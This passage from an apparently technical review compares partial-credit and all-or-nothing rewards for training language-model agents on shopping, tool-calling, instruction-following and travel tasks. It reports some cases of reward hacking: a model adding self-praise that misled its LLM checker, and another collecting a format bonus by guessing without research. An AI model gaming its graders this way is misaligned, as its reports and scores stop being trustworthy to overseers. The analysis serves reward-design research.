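Most of the agent's failures came from its choices after the search rather than from the frozen query writer, which limited reinforcement learning to ten suggested queries. The researchers tested this with an oracle, a program with access to the hidden reward. For each request, it went through every search result, tried every combination of options and bought the best one. With the query writer's top suggestion, the oracle completed 84.2% of the requests, compared with the agent's 29%. With the last query that a human expert used, it completed 87.8%.

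Yao and colleagues blame a loss of exploration. They describe the trained agent as more "greedy" and suggest adding a bonus for exploring. Their training already included a term that encourages varied actions, but it evidently didn't preserve enough exploration.

The stopping calculation in the previous section could explain why the agent bought so early, but not why it would skip an option on the page. If a shoe meets every requirement except size, and the page offers the requested size, one click raises the reward from 0.75 to 1. Clicking is still better with a discount of 0.95 for the extra step. An agent that skips such clicks has failed to learn the best policy under its reward. Partial credit may have made this failure more likely, because an agent that buys at once still earns something on most requests.

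Short episodes alone don't show that an agent is accepting worse matches. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), a language model trained on WebShop went from more than seven actions per episode to about four, while its success rate rose from 37% to over 85%. The 2022 agent is worrying because its option score fell and its success rate stayed flat as its episodes shortened.

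### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents do much better on both measures, and several of the papers reporting them train without partial credit. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original formula for testing but trains with a reward of 10 for a perfect purchase and 0 for any other outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) uses the same rule. *BLPO* (2026) and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also give 10 for success and 0 for failure.

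A sparse reward can work here because modern models can complete some requests before any training. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced the GiGPO training method, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 7.8% of requests. If those successes were spread evenly, about 48% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one.

The first six rows of the table are from that paper, and the last two are from Li and colleagues. Reflexion is a prompting method in which a model writes notes on its mistakes.

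| Agent | Score | Success rate | Average reward of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 31.8 | 23.7% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.5 | 35.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 26.4 | 7.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Reflexion | 58.1 | 28.8% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO | 79.3 | 66.1% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GiGPO | 86.2 | 75.2% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO (Li and colleagues) | 83.4 | 71.6% | 0.41 |
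| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with VH-GPO | 88.8 | 79.7% | 0.45 |

The score can still be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more requests than Qwen2.5-7B with Reflexion but scored almost 16 points lower. Its failures earned only 0.10 on average, probably because many of its attempts ended without a purchase, which earns nothing. A shopper might well prefer no purchase to an unwanted product. Score and success rate can also rank trained agents differently, though the gaps are smaller. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new method had the highest success rate, 71.5%, but GiGPO scored slightly higher with a success rate of 67.6%.

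The best agent in the table gets only about 9 of its 88.8 points from failed purchases, compared with 33.7 of 62.4 for the 2022 agent. The average failure earns about the same for both agents, so the difference comes from the best agent failing less often. Training for full success also produces partial matches, since an agent that has learned to find the right shoe will usually get most of the details right even when it gets one wrong.

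These gains can't be attributed to the change of reward, because the models are far more capable and the test conditions vary. The shop in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* has only 1,000 products, which makes it much easier to search than the original. For the same reason, a success rate above the 2022 experts' 59.6% doesn't show that an agent shops better than people. Results differ between papers even for the same method and model. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached a 56.8% success rate in the GiGPO paper and 71.6% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

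Even the large model Qwen3.5-397B, given only a prompt, succeeded on just 17.2% of requests in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to repair failed attempts, used a version of the shop with 100,000 products. Only 7% of attempts in a trial run earned the full reward, so the researchers made partial credit their main measure and kept success as a secondary one.

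A success-only reward can still reinforce failed purchases. The four papers with success-only rewards also subtract 0.1 for an invalid or badly formatted action. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, and one of them includes such an error. If the penalty is part of the reward that GRPO compares, the seven failures without the error each get an advantage of about 0.38, and training makes them more likely.

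Other researchers deal with skipped options directly. *From History to State* (2026) gives a reward of 3 for a perfect purchase and 0.15 for selecting a required option, and subtracts 0.25 for buying before all the required options are selected. *SkillBrew* (2026) instead gives its shopping agent written instructions, which include a warning not to click "Buy" as a fallback when stuck, since an incomplete purchase ends the episode with only a partial match.

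### What newer shopping tests count

Newer tests often separate the qualities a product must have from those that are merely desirable. *ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SmartShopBench, a set of 1,680 shopping queries, 120 of them for testing. The agent recommends products and explains its choices. Each response must pass three basic checks: the products are right, the text is relevant, and the descriptions match the real products. Another grader judges the structure and depth of the advice.

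Their training reward combines these in a gate. With *q* as the quality mark between 0 and 1, the main part is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,q^5 & \text{if all three basic checks pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A well-written recommendation for the wrong product earns nothing. The bonus for quality depends on the fifth power of the quality mark, *q*, so a mark of 0.7 adds only 0.08, while a perfect mark adds 0.5. The researchers chose this shape to stop the agent from settling for answers that barely pass. The agent earns a further small reward for good tool use only if it passes the basic checks and *q* is at least 0.7.

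| Model | Passed all basic checks | Passed in all four runs | Quality mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 75.9% | 42.5% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 8.3% | 0% | 0.70 |
| ChatShopBuddy before reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 18.3% | 0.48 |
| ChatShopBuddy | 75.2% | 34.2% | 0.63 |
| ChatShopBuddy without the hierarchical reward | 66.5% | 26.9% | 0.65 |

Qwen3-235B had the highest quality mark of any model tested, but only 8.3% of its responses passed the basic checks. A reward that averaged the two grades would have given it a lot of credit. When trained without the hierarchical reward, ChatShopBuddy scored almost nine points lower on the basic checks and slightly higher on quality, which is the kind of trade the gate should prevent. With 120 test queries, the difference in quality is too small to matter. The column for all four runs is a stricter measure of reliability,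 and shoppers care whether an agent gets a request right every time.

*HyperMCTS* (2026) is stricter about single products. It instructs the model that judges shopping carts to fail any product that meets most but not all constraints. If the request is for more than 200 four-star reviews, a product with 199 fails, though many shoppers would accept it. *RealWorldShop* (2026) similarly forbids the agent to break hard constraints during a conversation. If the shopper changes one, the agent must discard any candidates that no longer fit.

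### Requests that no product can satisfy

Every WebShop request has at least one full match, so the test doesn't measure how an agent handles an impossible request. Training on such requests with WebShop's reward would encourage the agent to buy a near miss. If a shopper wants the waterproof shoe in size 15 and the shop has none, buying a size 14 earns 0.75, while reporting that the shop has no size 15 earns 0. A sparse success reward removes the incentive to buy the wrong shoe, but it gives the agent no reason to report the problem, because both outcomes earn 0.

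A designer could add a reward of 1 for correctly reporting that nothing fits. An agent that can get 0.75 by buying a near miss would then gain from reporting only if it were more than 75% sure that no full match exists. If the request had ten requirements and the near miss scored 0.9, the agent would have to be more than 90% sure. Under a sparse reward, a near miss scores nothing, so even a less confident agent would report that nothing fits. The risk then is that the agent gives up on requests it could have completed.

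Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BENCH2ROBUST* with customer-service agents whose tools can fail. In some training tasks, retrying the same tool works. In others, the agent has to switch to a different tool. In a third group, every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and escalate, for example by transferring the customer to a person.

Their reward for a completed task starts at 1 and falls if the agent takes too long. A failed task earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions the agent carried out. The researchers included this partial credit because, without it, 38% of the training tasks gave every attempt the same reward. The low cap makes near misses much less attractive than in WebShop. An agent that fails after carrying out nine of ten required actions earns 0.27, while one that completes the task at the 25-step limit earns 0.74, before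 any penalty for repeated calls.

Escalating correctly adds nothing to the reward. On an impossible task, an agent that escalates immediately earns 0, while one that first carries out half the required actions can earn 0.15. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to stop too soon.

During training, the share of episodes that ended in escalation rose from 23.7% before the agent met impossible tasks to 33.3% in later phases. This doesn't show that the agent learned when to stop, because impossible tasks made up 10% and then 25% of the later phases, so escalation should rise even if the agent's judgement stayed the same. The agent's prompt also told it to transfer the customer only after trying the other routes. The researchers treat the figure as a check on training progress, and they measured final performance only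 on tasks that could be completed. The failures in the study involve broken tools, so the results may not carry over to a shop that lacks the right product.

Some requests can be met only if the agent drops the less important requirements. In one task from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the buyer wanted the highest-quality product that cost no more than 140 dollars and had a warranty of at least 12 months. No such product also matched the optional filters for same-day delivery and pickup, so the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, removed those filters in the order the task required. It then found two suitable products and bought the one that cost 91 dollars and had a quality score of 82, even though the other cost 108 dollars and had a score of 96.

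The purchase scored 0.714. The agent received 0.286 for relaxing the filters correctly and the rest for keeping to the firm limits and recording both candidates. It lost 0.286 for choosing the wrong product. This kind of compromise was possible because the task instructions specified which filters were optional and in what order to drop them. WebShop's reward treats a missing size like any other missing requirement, so an agent can't learn from it which requirements a shopper would be willing to give up.

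## Partial credit compared with sparse success rewards

The main cost of a sparse success reward is wasted attempts, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains no success with probability

$$(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Empty groups of 8 | Empty groups of 16 | Empty groups of 64 |
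|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Almost none |

When *p* = 5%, a developer using groups of eight has to generate about three groups to get one that contains a success. When *p* = 1%, the developer has to generate about thirteen.

The waste is greater when requests vary in difficulty. Suppose the average success rate is 5%, but the agent succeeds 10% of the time on half the requests and never on the others. About 72% of groups of eight attempts then contain no successes, compared with 66% if the rate were 5% on every request. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of training an open language model, reports an extreme spread of this kind. When the model tried each of a large set of web research questions eight times, it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. On nearly half the questions, therefore,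 all eight attempts had the same outcome, so there were no successes and failures to compare.

Partial credit lets an agent learn from most groups of attempts in which none fully succeeds. Suppose a shopping agent meets each of the four shoe requirements half the time, independently. It finds a full match in about 6% of attempts, so 60% of groups of eight contain none. With partial credit, all eight purchases earn the same reward only if they meet the same number of requirements, which happens in fewer than one group in 2,000. The agent can therefore learn from almost every group, but in most of them the best purchase it can reinforce is a near miss.

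Partial credit does not have this advantage late in training. When an agent succeeds 95% of the time, all eight attempts are full matches in 66% of groups, and the partial-credit and sparse rewards are then both 1 for every attempt.

This arithmetic shows how often an agent gets a signal, but not whether the signal leads to more completed requests. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the reward, and their results conflict.

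### Long instructions: all-or-nothing did best overall

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, to follow complex instructions. One model wrote a rubric for each training prompt, and a second checked the response against every criterion. The researchers compared three rewards: 1 only if the response met all the criteria, the share of criteria met, and the average of those two.

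Their test has 1,645 prompts in three categories: single requests with many instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations governed by a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Prompts average six to ten criteria, depending on the category, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion for its prompt.

| Reward | Complex requests | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
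|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 as printed, 52.8 from the columns |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The paper ranks the hybrid second, with an average of 55.7. But the hybrid's three category results average 52.8, which would put it last. The 55.7 may be a copying error, since it is also the hybrid's result on complex requests. All-or-nothing has the highest average either way.

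The share-based reward, however, did eight points better than the all-or-nothing reward on instructions from earlier in a conversation. On complex single requests, it left the model almost eleven points worse than before training. The paper's average gives the three categories equal weight, although the conversation category has the most prompts. If every prompt counts equally, the all-or-nothing reward's lead over the share-based reward shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.0.

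He and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain the result. The all-or-nothing reward may push the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the test counts. The share-based reward may also pick up more noise from the model that checks the criteria.

Noise in the checker could count for or against partial credit. As with WebShop's checkers, a perfect response loses less reward under the share-based rule when one criterion is wrongly rejected. But when no response in a group is complete, an all-or-nothing reward is usually 0 for all of them, while the shares may differ only because of the checker's mistakes. The checker probably made many mistakes, since its agreement with human judges had an F1 of just 0.728.

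The rubrics may also have contributed to the gap, though nobody has tested this. Early in the project, the model learned to add remarks praising its own response, which misled the checker. He and colleagues therefore added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off before the end. Under all-or-nothing rewards, failing either criterion removes the whole reward. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, failing one of ten loses only a tenth, so self-praise still raises the reward if it fools the checker on two others.

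### Tool calls: two papers with opposite conclusions

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call tools. Their model, Tool-N1, earned a reward of 1 only if it put its reasoning and its call in the required format, chose the right function and got every argument right. In one partial-credit version, a wrong call still earned 0.2 if the reasoning format was correct. A second version added another 0.2 if the function name was right. They also tried a binary reward that did not require the reasoning format.

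They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. Its "non-live" half consists of synthetic requests, and its "live" half consists of requests from real-world use.

| Reward | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, reasoning format required | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for the format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for the function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
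| Binary, reasoning format not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

The strict binary reward scored highest. The binary reward without the format requirement scored lowest, 2.9 points behind, and both forms of partial credit fell in between. The reward's requirements therefore mattered at least as much as whether it gave partial credit.

The credit for function names raised accuracy on synthetic requests by 0.7 points and lowered it on real ones by 3.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of binary rewards to less reward hacking. They argue that a model given partial credit may learn superficial features, such as the format, without learning to produce a working call. This explanation is plausible given the scores, but they did not test it separately.

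In *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), more detailed partial credit worked better. The researchers trained three small models on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per prompt. Every version of the reward gave one point for the right format and between −3 and 3 points for the tool calls. The most detailed version gave credit for overlap with the correct tool names and argument names, and for each correct argument value. The strictest gave the three points only if the whole set of calls matched the correct set exactly.

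| Credit for the calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| Overlap in names, plus each correct value | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Exact names, plus each correct value | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| Exact arguments for each call | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
| Exact match of the whole set | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

The most detailed reward gave all three models their highest overall accuracy on a version of BFCL that also includes longer conversations and requests that none of the tools can help with. It beat the strictest reward by 9.5 points on the smaller Qwen model and 8.2 on Llama, but by only 1.6 on the larger Qwen model.

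The two large gaps are in different skills. On Llama, the detailed reward produced more correct calls (74% against 52% on one of the synthetic tests). On the smaller Qwen model, scores on that test were almost the same (78% against 76%), and the large gap was in recognising that no tool fitted the request. The model did this 56% of the time with the most detailed reward and 12% with the strictest. Before training it had managed 82%, probably because it rarely made a usable call at all.

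The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even the strictest reward in *ToolRL* kept the separate point for format, so a wrong call earned −2 in the right format and −3 in the wrong one, while a correct call earned 4. That one-point difference is a seventh of the full range, close to the 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues gave for format in one of their partial-credit versions. Qian and colleagues did not test a reward that gave a wrong call nothing for its format, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one that gave credit for individual arguments.

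Both papers also found that giving more credit for format made results worse. When Qian and colleagues raised format's share of the reward range from a seventh to a third, accuracy fell on all three models, by 6.7 points on the smallest and by 1 to 2 points on the others. Format is usually easy to learn, while the argument values are the hard part of a call. The two sets of results would be consistent if credit for hard parts helps and credit for easy parts distracts, but no one has tested both kinds of credit on the same model.

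### Travel plans: little difference in full success

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on the tool-using version of TravelPlanner, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. The dense reward added up all the separate measures, from the share of constraints met to the pass-or-fail scores for whole categories. The category reward counted only the pass-or-fail scores for common sense, stated needs and the whole plan. The sparse reward counted only fully correct plans. The staged reward, modelled on Planner-R1, started dense and ended sparse.

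The researchers trained each model on 1,000 synthetic queries in groups of eight and tested it on 1,000 others. They also had the trained models answer seven sets of factual questions using a Wikipedia search tool, to see whether the training had helped or harmed their other abilities. The figures are percentages.

| Reward | Plans correct, 1.5B | Plans correct, 3B | Plans correct, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
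|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Category | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards alone are suboptimal, because the sparse reward was not the best at any model size in their table. This is weak evidence, since the sparse reward came second on two of the three models and was never more than two points from the dense one. With 1,000 test queries, the difference between two models has a standard error of about two points, so gaps this small could be due to chance. The dense reward's lead of almost six points over the staged one at 7B is less likely to be due to chance.

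The dense reward did produce more near misses. Subtracting the fully correct plans from those that follow all the common-sense rules gives the share that failed only on the traveller's stated needs:

| Model | Dense: common sense passed | Dense: passed but not fully correct | Sparse: common sense passed | Sparse: passed but not fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.6 | 38.5 | 68.2 | 34.4 |
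| 3B | 82.5 | 35.5 | 76.1 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 87.4 | 24.6 | 78.3 | 17.4 |

For the 7B model, the dense reward raised the share of plans that followed every common-sense rule by 9.1 percentage points, but the share of fully correct plans by only 1.9. The additional near misses mostly replaced worse plans rather than correct ones, so a traveller willing to fix a plan by hand would be better off with the dense reward.

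Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained each model on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, which helped the sparse reward by making successes more common. Without that training, the 7B model completed 0.1% of test queries. At that rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. With the training, it completed 19.7%, and the share of groups with no successes would fall to about 17%. The same calculation gives 35% for the 3B model and 56% for the 1.5B model. These estimates assume that the models succeeded as often on the training queries as on the test queries.

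Results outside the training task were also mixed. At 7B, the dense reward reduced accuracy on the factual questions by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues say that overly dense rewards made the model fit the travel task too closely. But the sparse reward also reduced accuracy, by 3.2 points, and at 1.5B the dense reward did better than the sparse one. Only the category reward raised accuracy on the questions at all three sizes while remaining competitive on travel.

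The training method made as much difference as the reward. On the 1.5B model with the category reward, the researchers replaced GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every reward is the same. Success rose from 30.1% to 36.9%, a bigger difference than the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards. On the 7B model with the dense reward, the same switch lowered success from 62.8% to 58.4%.

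### Developers who chose all-or-nothing

Agentica and Together AI used an all-or-nothing reward to train DeepCoder, a programming model, on 24,000 problems. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the model earned a reward only if its program passed all 15 of a problem's hardest tests, measured by input length, within a time limit. The developers wanted to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* gives the same reason for rejecting partial rewards.

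In 2025, DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting. This shows that a strict reward can work, but not that it works better than rewarding the share of tests passed. The VeRPO experiments compared the two and had mixed results.

Amazon made a similar choice for the instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air. Chang and colleagues gave a positive reward only if the response met every item in its rubric. They used 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints that programs could check, and 13,000 conversations with an average of 2.7 rubric items, some of which a language model had to judge. After this stage, the model followed every instruction in 62.9% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 45.5%, and in 77.8% of IFBench prompts, up from 63.8%.

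As with DeepCoder, the training data was also new, so these gains can't be attributed to the reward alone. But the data preparation shows that an all-or-nothing reward needs carefully filtered prompts. The researchers dropped prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time, and prompts that a stronger model couldn't pass in four attempts. One faulty check can also make an all-or-nothing reward impossible to earn, and DeepCoder's developers removed problems whose reference solutions failed a test.

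Chang and colleagues also restricted their rubrics to things a response must do. When they added desirable but optional items, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the model began to write long, redundant responses to cover as many items as possible. An all-or-nothing reward depends on a sensible list of requirements, because it makes any optional item on the list compulsory.

The researchers did use partial credit later, when they trained the model to research questions on the web. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and an incomplete list could earn part of the reward. This suits the task because a list with four of the five correct names is often useful. The researchers removed an earlier bonus for putting the answer in the required format, because the model learned to collect it by guessing without doing any research.

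### Why the results disagree

The starting success rate explains more of the disagreement than any other factor, although the evidence is mostly indirect. The next table gives each model's success rate on the test before reinforcement learning, and its final success rate with partial credit minus its final rate with the strictest reward tested. The table includes the earlier *ScopeIF* experiments, using the plain share of requirements met as the partial-credit reward. For the two tool-call papers, success means overall accuracy, and the partial-credit version is the one with the most detailed credit.

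| Comparison | Model | Success at the start | Advantage of partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ScopeIF*, written text | Qwen3-4B | 5% | +2.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, travel | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7% | −0.7 |
| *ScopeIF*, written text | Qwen3-8B | 7% | +3.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, travel | Qwen2.5-3B | 12% | +0.4 |
| Qian and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19% | +9.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, travel | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | +1.9 |
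| Qian and colleagues, tool calls | Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | +8.2 |
| Qian and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | +1.6 |
| He and colleagues, instructions | Llama 4 Maverick | 51% | −4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool calls | Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | −2.2 |

Partial credit did better than sparse rewards, or about as well, in every comparison where the model's initial success rate was below a third, and worse in the two where it was above half. This is what we would expect from the calculation of empty groups. A model that already succeeds half the time gets a regular signal from a sparse reward, so partial credit adds little and can still train the model towards near misses.

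Only two comparisons have starting rates above 50%, and they differ from the others in much more than the starting rate. The tests are different, and success on a test may not match success on the training prompts. The starting rate for Tool-N1 is also uncertain, because the paper gives the untrained model's average as 77% in one table and 68% in another. Among comparisons with starting rates below a third, the advantage doesn't shrink steadily as the starting rate rises.

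Two experiments give more direct support. In the experiment with pairs of writing constraints, a binary reward often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start. Wu and colleagues kept the staged reward and varied the difficulty of the training queries. Their 3B model completed 49.9% of the test queries after training on a mixture of easy and hard queries, but only 25.9% after training on hard queries alone. They attribute the drop to the rarity of successful attempts, though a model also learns different things from hard queries than from easy ones. No one has varied a single model's starting success rate over a wide range and compared the two rewards at each point.

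**Unequal difficulty.** The writing-constraint experiment also included a small test of unequal difficulty, and found that training with partial credit could stall when one constraint was much easier than the other. The same effect might explain why credit for format and function names held Tool-N1 back, and why the share-based reward did so badly on AdvancedIF's complex requests. This is conjecture, because neither paper reports how often the model met each requirement at the start of training.

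**Length of the task.** Partial credit should help more on longer tasks, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Yet the choice of reward made some of the smallest differences on the travel task, which took about nine tool calls in the example plans. Training on examples had already made success fairly common there, so length may matter only because it lowers the success rate. None of these papers varied task length and reward together.

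Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need staged guidance, while larger ones can use dense rewards directly. This fits their results for the staged reward, which was best on the two smaller models and worst on the largest. But model size had no clear effect on the gap between dense and sparse rewards. In *ToolRL*, that gap was 1.6 points for the 3B Qwen model and 8.2 for the 3B Llama model, which had started out less accurate. Ability on the task seems to matter more than the number of parameters, though with so few models this is only a guess.

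AdvancedIF measures only full success, which matches the all-or-nothing reward. This match can't fully explain why that reward did better, because *ScopeIF* also measured full success and partial credit did better there. But measuring only full success may still hide a benefit of partial credit. He et al. don't report the share of criteria met, so their model trained on that share could have met more requirements on average while completing fewer requests. The travel results show that a test of full success can miss a large improvement in how many individual requirements are met.

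Chang and colleagues tested whether GRPO's scaling makes noisy partial credit harmful. Their web research judge did not always give the same answer the same mark, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can give a small marking error as much weight as a real solution. They trained with and without this division, keeping everything else the same, including the partial credit. Without the division, the pass rate on held-out questions was higher at every matched point in training, ranging from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

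The main tables in all these papers give one result for each reward, without the variation between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between rewards mean little.

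## Guiding the agent without paying for a near miss

A designer who wants only full matches may still need partial credit to help a weak agent start learning. Four methods are meant to provide this early guidance without teaching the agent to settle for near misses. The designer can cancel the credit by the end of the episode, cap it below the reward for success, phase it out during training, or rewrite the request so that a failed attempt counts as a success.

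### Credit that cancels out

The obvious way to guide a shopping agent is to give it a bonus for each useful step, such as opening the page of a suitable shoe, but the agent may then collect bonuses instead of finishing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent a seemingly reasonable extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal, and the agent rode in a loop, collecting the reward over and over. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which course of action earns the most reward.

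Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a kind of bonus in 1999 that avoids both problems, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state the agent can be in a potential, Φ, which estimates how promising that state is. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the bonus is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. An agent that opens a promising page gains credit, but it loses that credit if it goes back, so it can't profit from a loop.

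In the earlier request for a size 9 shoe, the potential could be the share of the four requirements met so far. Suppose the agent starts from the search results, with a potential of 0, and buys a shoe in three steps. The purchase ends the episode, and the final state has a potential of 0. Without discounting, the bonuses are:

| Step | Potential afterwards, size 9 | Bonus, size 9 | Potential afterwards, size 8 | Bonus, size 8 |
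|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the page of a suitable shoe | 0.75 | +0.75 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| Select a size | 1 | +0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Buy | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

Selecting size 9 earns a bonus at once, which helps a training method that learns from single steps. Everything the agent has gained this way is subtracted at the last step, leaving only the sparse reward for the purchase, which is 1 for the size 9 shoe and 0 for the size 8.

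Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this happens in any episode. If *U* is the total reward without shaping, the total with shaping after *N* steps is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the potentials between the first and the last cancel. The starting potential, Φ(*s*₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect its choices. The final potential, Φ(*s_N*), can affect them, and Grześ concludes that it must be zero. In his example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Unless the discount is severe, the agent prefers the ending with no reward.

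In the shoe example, leaving the final potential at the share of requirements met would bring back partial credit. The size 8 shoe would earn 0.75 in total, and the size 9 shoe would earn 2. The final potential also has to be zero when an agent runs out of steps. Otherwise, the agent earns credit for stopping on a promising page.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that when the final potential is zero, shaping changes the average return of every policy by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this is true even if the potential is a poor estimate or changes during training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as changing an agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, so a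 bad potential can still waste time by starting the agent with misleading estimates.

### Why cancelling credit does little for GRPO

Basic GRPO compares the total rewards of whole attempts. If the bonuses in each attempt add up to the same constant, they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Eight failed purchases still have equal totals, as they would under a sparse reward alone.

The same problem arises when a checker scores text only once. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies the shaping formula to a language model's response, treating each partial response as a state. Under GRPO, the terms reduce to a single bonus for the finished response. The designer can either set the final potential to zero, which leaves no guidance, or accept an ordinary bonus, which Grześ's argument does not cover.

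Potentials are more useful if the training method gives each action its own advantage. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for WebShop and for ALFWorld, a simulated household. It estimates a state's potential as the average return of the group's attempts that passed through that state. An action's credit is the change in potential it causes, compared with other actions from the same state.

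Suppose eight attempts start from the same search results, and only a full match earns a reward. Four open the right shoe's page, where two select the correct size, 9, and two select size 8. The other four buy something else. Without discounting, the search results have a potential of 0.25, because two of the eight attempts succeed. The shoe's page has a potential of 0.5. Opening that page therefore earns +0.25, even in the two attempts that go on to fail, and selecting size 8 earns −0.5. This rewards the agent for finding the shoe without rewarding it for buying the wrong size.

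The method adds this signal to GiGPO's step-level advantages, with less weight on tasks that the agent already completes often. Zheng and colleagues state that the method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it uses the differences as advantages, not as rewards. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the reward is strictly sparse, every potential is zero, so the method can't help with the requests where guidance matters most.

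### Credit with a cap

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, keep partial credit but cap it. Their method, final-volume-preserving reward shaping, gives a reward of 1 in any state that meets the goal and at most Δ in every other state, where Δ is less than 1. The designer can choose any rewards up to that cap for the states that don't meet the goal.

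They prove that for any such cap, however close to 1, there is a discount factor below 1 at which the best policy ends up in the goal states and stays there. This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping because it covers only where the best policy ends up, and the route may be different or longer.

The proof compares two options for an agent that earns a reward at every step indefinitely. Outside the goal, it can earn at most Δ per step. If it heads straight for the goal and arrives after *t*₀ steps, it earns 1 per step from then on, discounted for the delay. Going to the goal is certainly better if

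$$\gamma > \Delta^{1/(t_0 - 1)}$$

An agent that can buy only once faces the same inequality, if it has to choose between a near miss now and a certain full match at step *t*₀. The table gives the lowest discount factor that satisfies it:

| Cap on incomplete outcomes | Goal 10 steps away | Goal 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
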